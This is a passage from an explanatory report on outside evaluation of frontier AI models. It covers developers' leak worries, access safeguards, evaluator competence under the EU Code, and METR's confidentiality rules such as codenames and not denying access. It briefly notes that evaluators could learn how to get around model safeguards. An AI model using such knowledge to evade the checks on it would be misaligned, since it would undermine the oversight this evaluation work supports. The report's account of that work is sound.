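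Developers' most serious worry is leaks. An evaluator who can retrain a model or study its filters will learn how to get around its safeguards, and that knowledge would be useful to criminals. The probabilities a model assigns to words can reveal details of its design. Evaluators who work for several companies might unintentionally carry ideas from one to another. An industry paper on a draft of the Code, *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, objected to giving evaluators "non-restrictive" access and favored methods such as outside research and rewards for reporting flaws after release.

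Charnock and colleagues reply that other industries already share sensitive information with outsiders. Companies can give evaluators temporary accounts, limit each evaluator's access to what the job requires, record everything they do, and provide reading rooms on company premises. These measures won't remove the risk, but outside research after release would come too late to keep a dangerous model from the public. The final Code calls for "adequate" access and lets developers take security measures.

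Outside evaluations also take up the company's staff time. Somebody has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, often just before a release, when everyone is busy. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate the work and using standard terms, so that the two sides don't negotiate each evaluation from the beginning. This should help most with repeated evaluations, since a first evaluation at AL2 or AL3 will still take a lot of engineering.

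The Forum also worries about competence. Few organizations can do this work well, their methods vary in quality, and few people know both biology and how to elicit an AI model's abilities. A bad evaluator can do harm by missing a danger or raising a false alarm. The Code therefore requires good information security and expertise, such as a relevant PhD, three years' relevant work, or having designed a widely used test. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes accreditation and a body that could withdraw it from poor auditors. But evaluators become competent by evaluating models, so a company that refuses access until they improve will prolong the shortage.

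### What METR's staff may not say

Evaluators get access partly by promising confidentiality. Under rules METR described in February 2026, it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. The strictest level covers unreleased models, including their abilities, who made them and when METR is testing them. Only the researchers working on an evaluation can see the model's answers. They give the model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and call its developer the "playful-panda lab" even when everyone in the conversation knows which company it is.

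METR staff may not use non-public information to comment on a developer. They may make a specific point that public evidence supports, for example that a company's safety policy lacks something METR recommends. Outside official statements, they should avoid saying that no company has a model close to being able to do some task. Because they may have tested unreleased models, saying this could reveal what those models can't do.

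METR warns its staff against confirming that they don't have access to a model, because denials can reveal which model they do have. Suppose a reporter has heard that METR is testing a new model from one of four companies and asks about each in turn. If the answers are "no", "no", "no comment" and "no", the reporter knows it is the third. METR's list of easy mistakes also includes revealing names on meeting-room calendars and betting on public prediction markets about things staff may know from their work.

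These rules address much of the developers' worry about leaks, but they have drawbacks. Few people inside METR can see a model's answers, so few can notice a grading mistake. The public also can't learn anything from METR's silence. If its researchers found that an unreleased model could break into well-defended networks, they could say no more in public than if they had found nothing. Any official warning would depend on what METR and the developer had agreed before the test.
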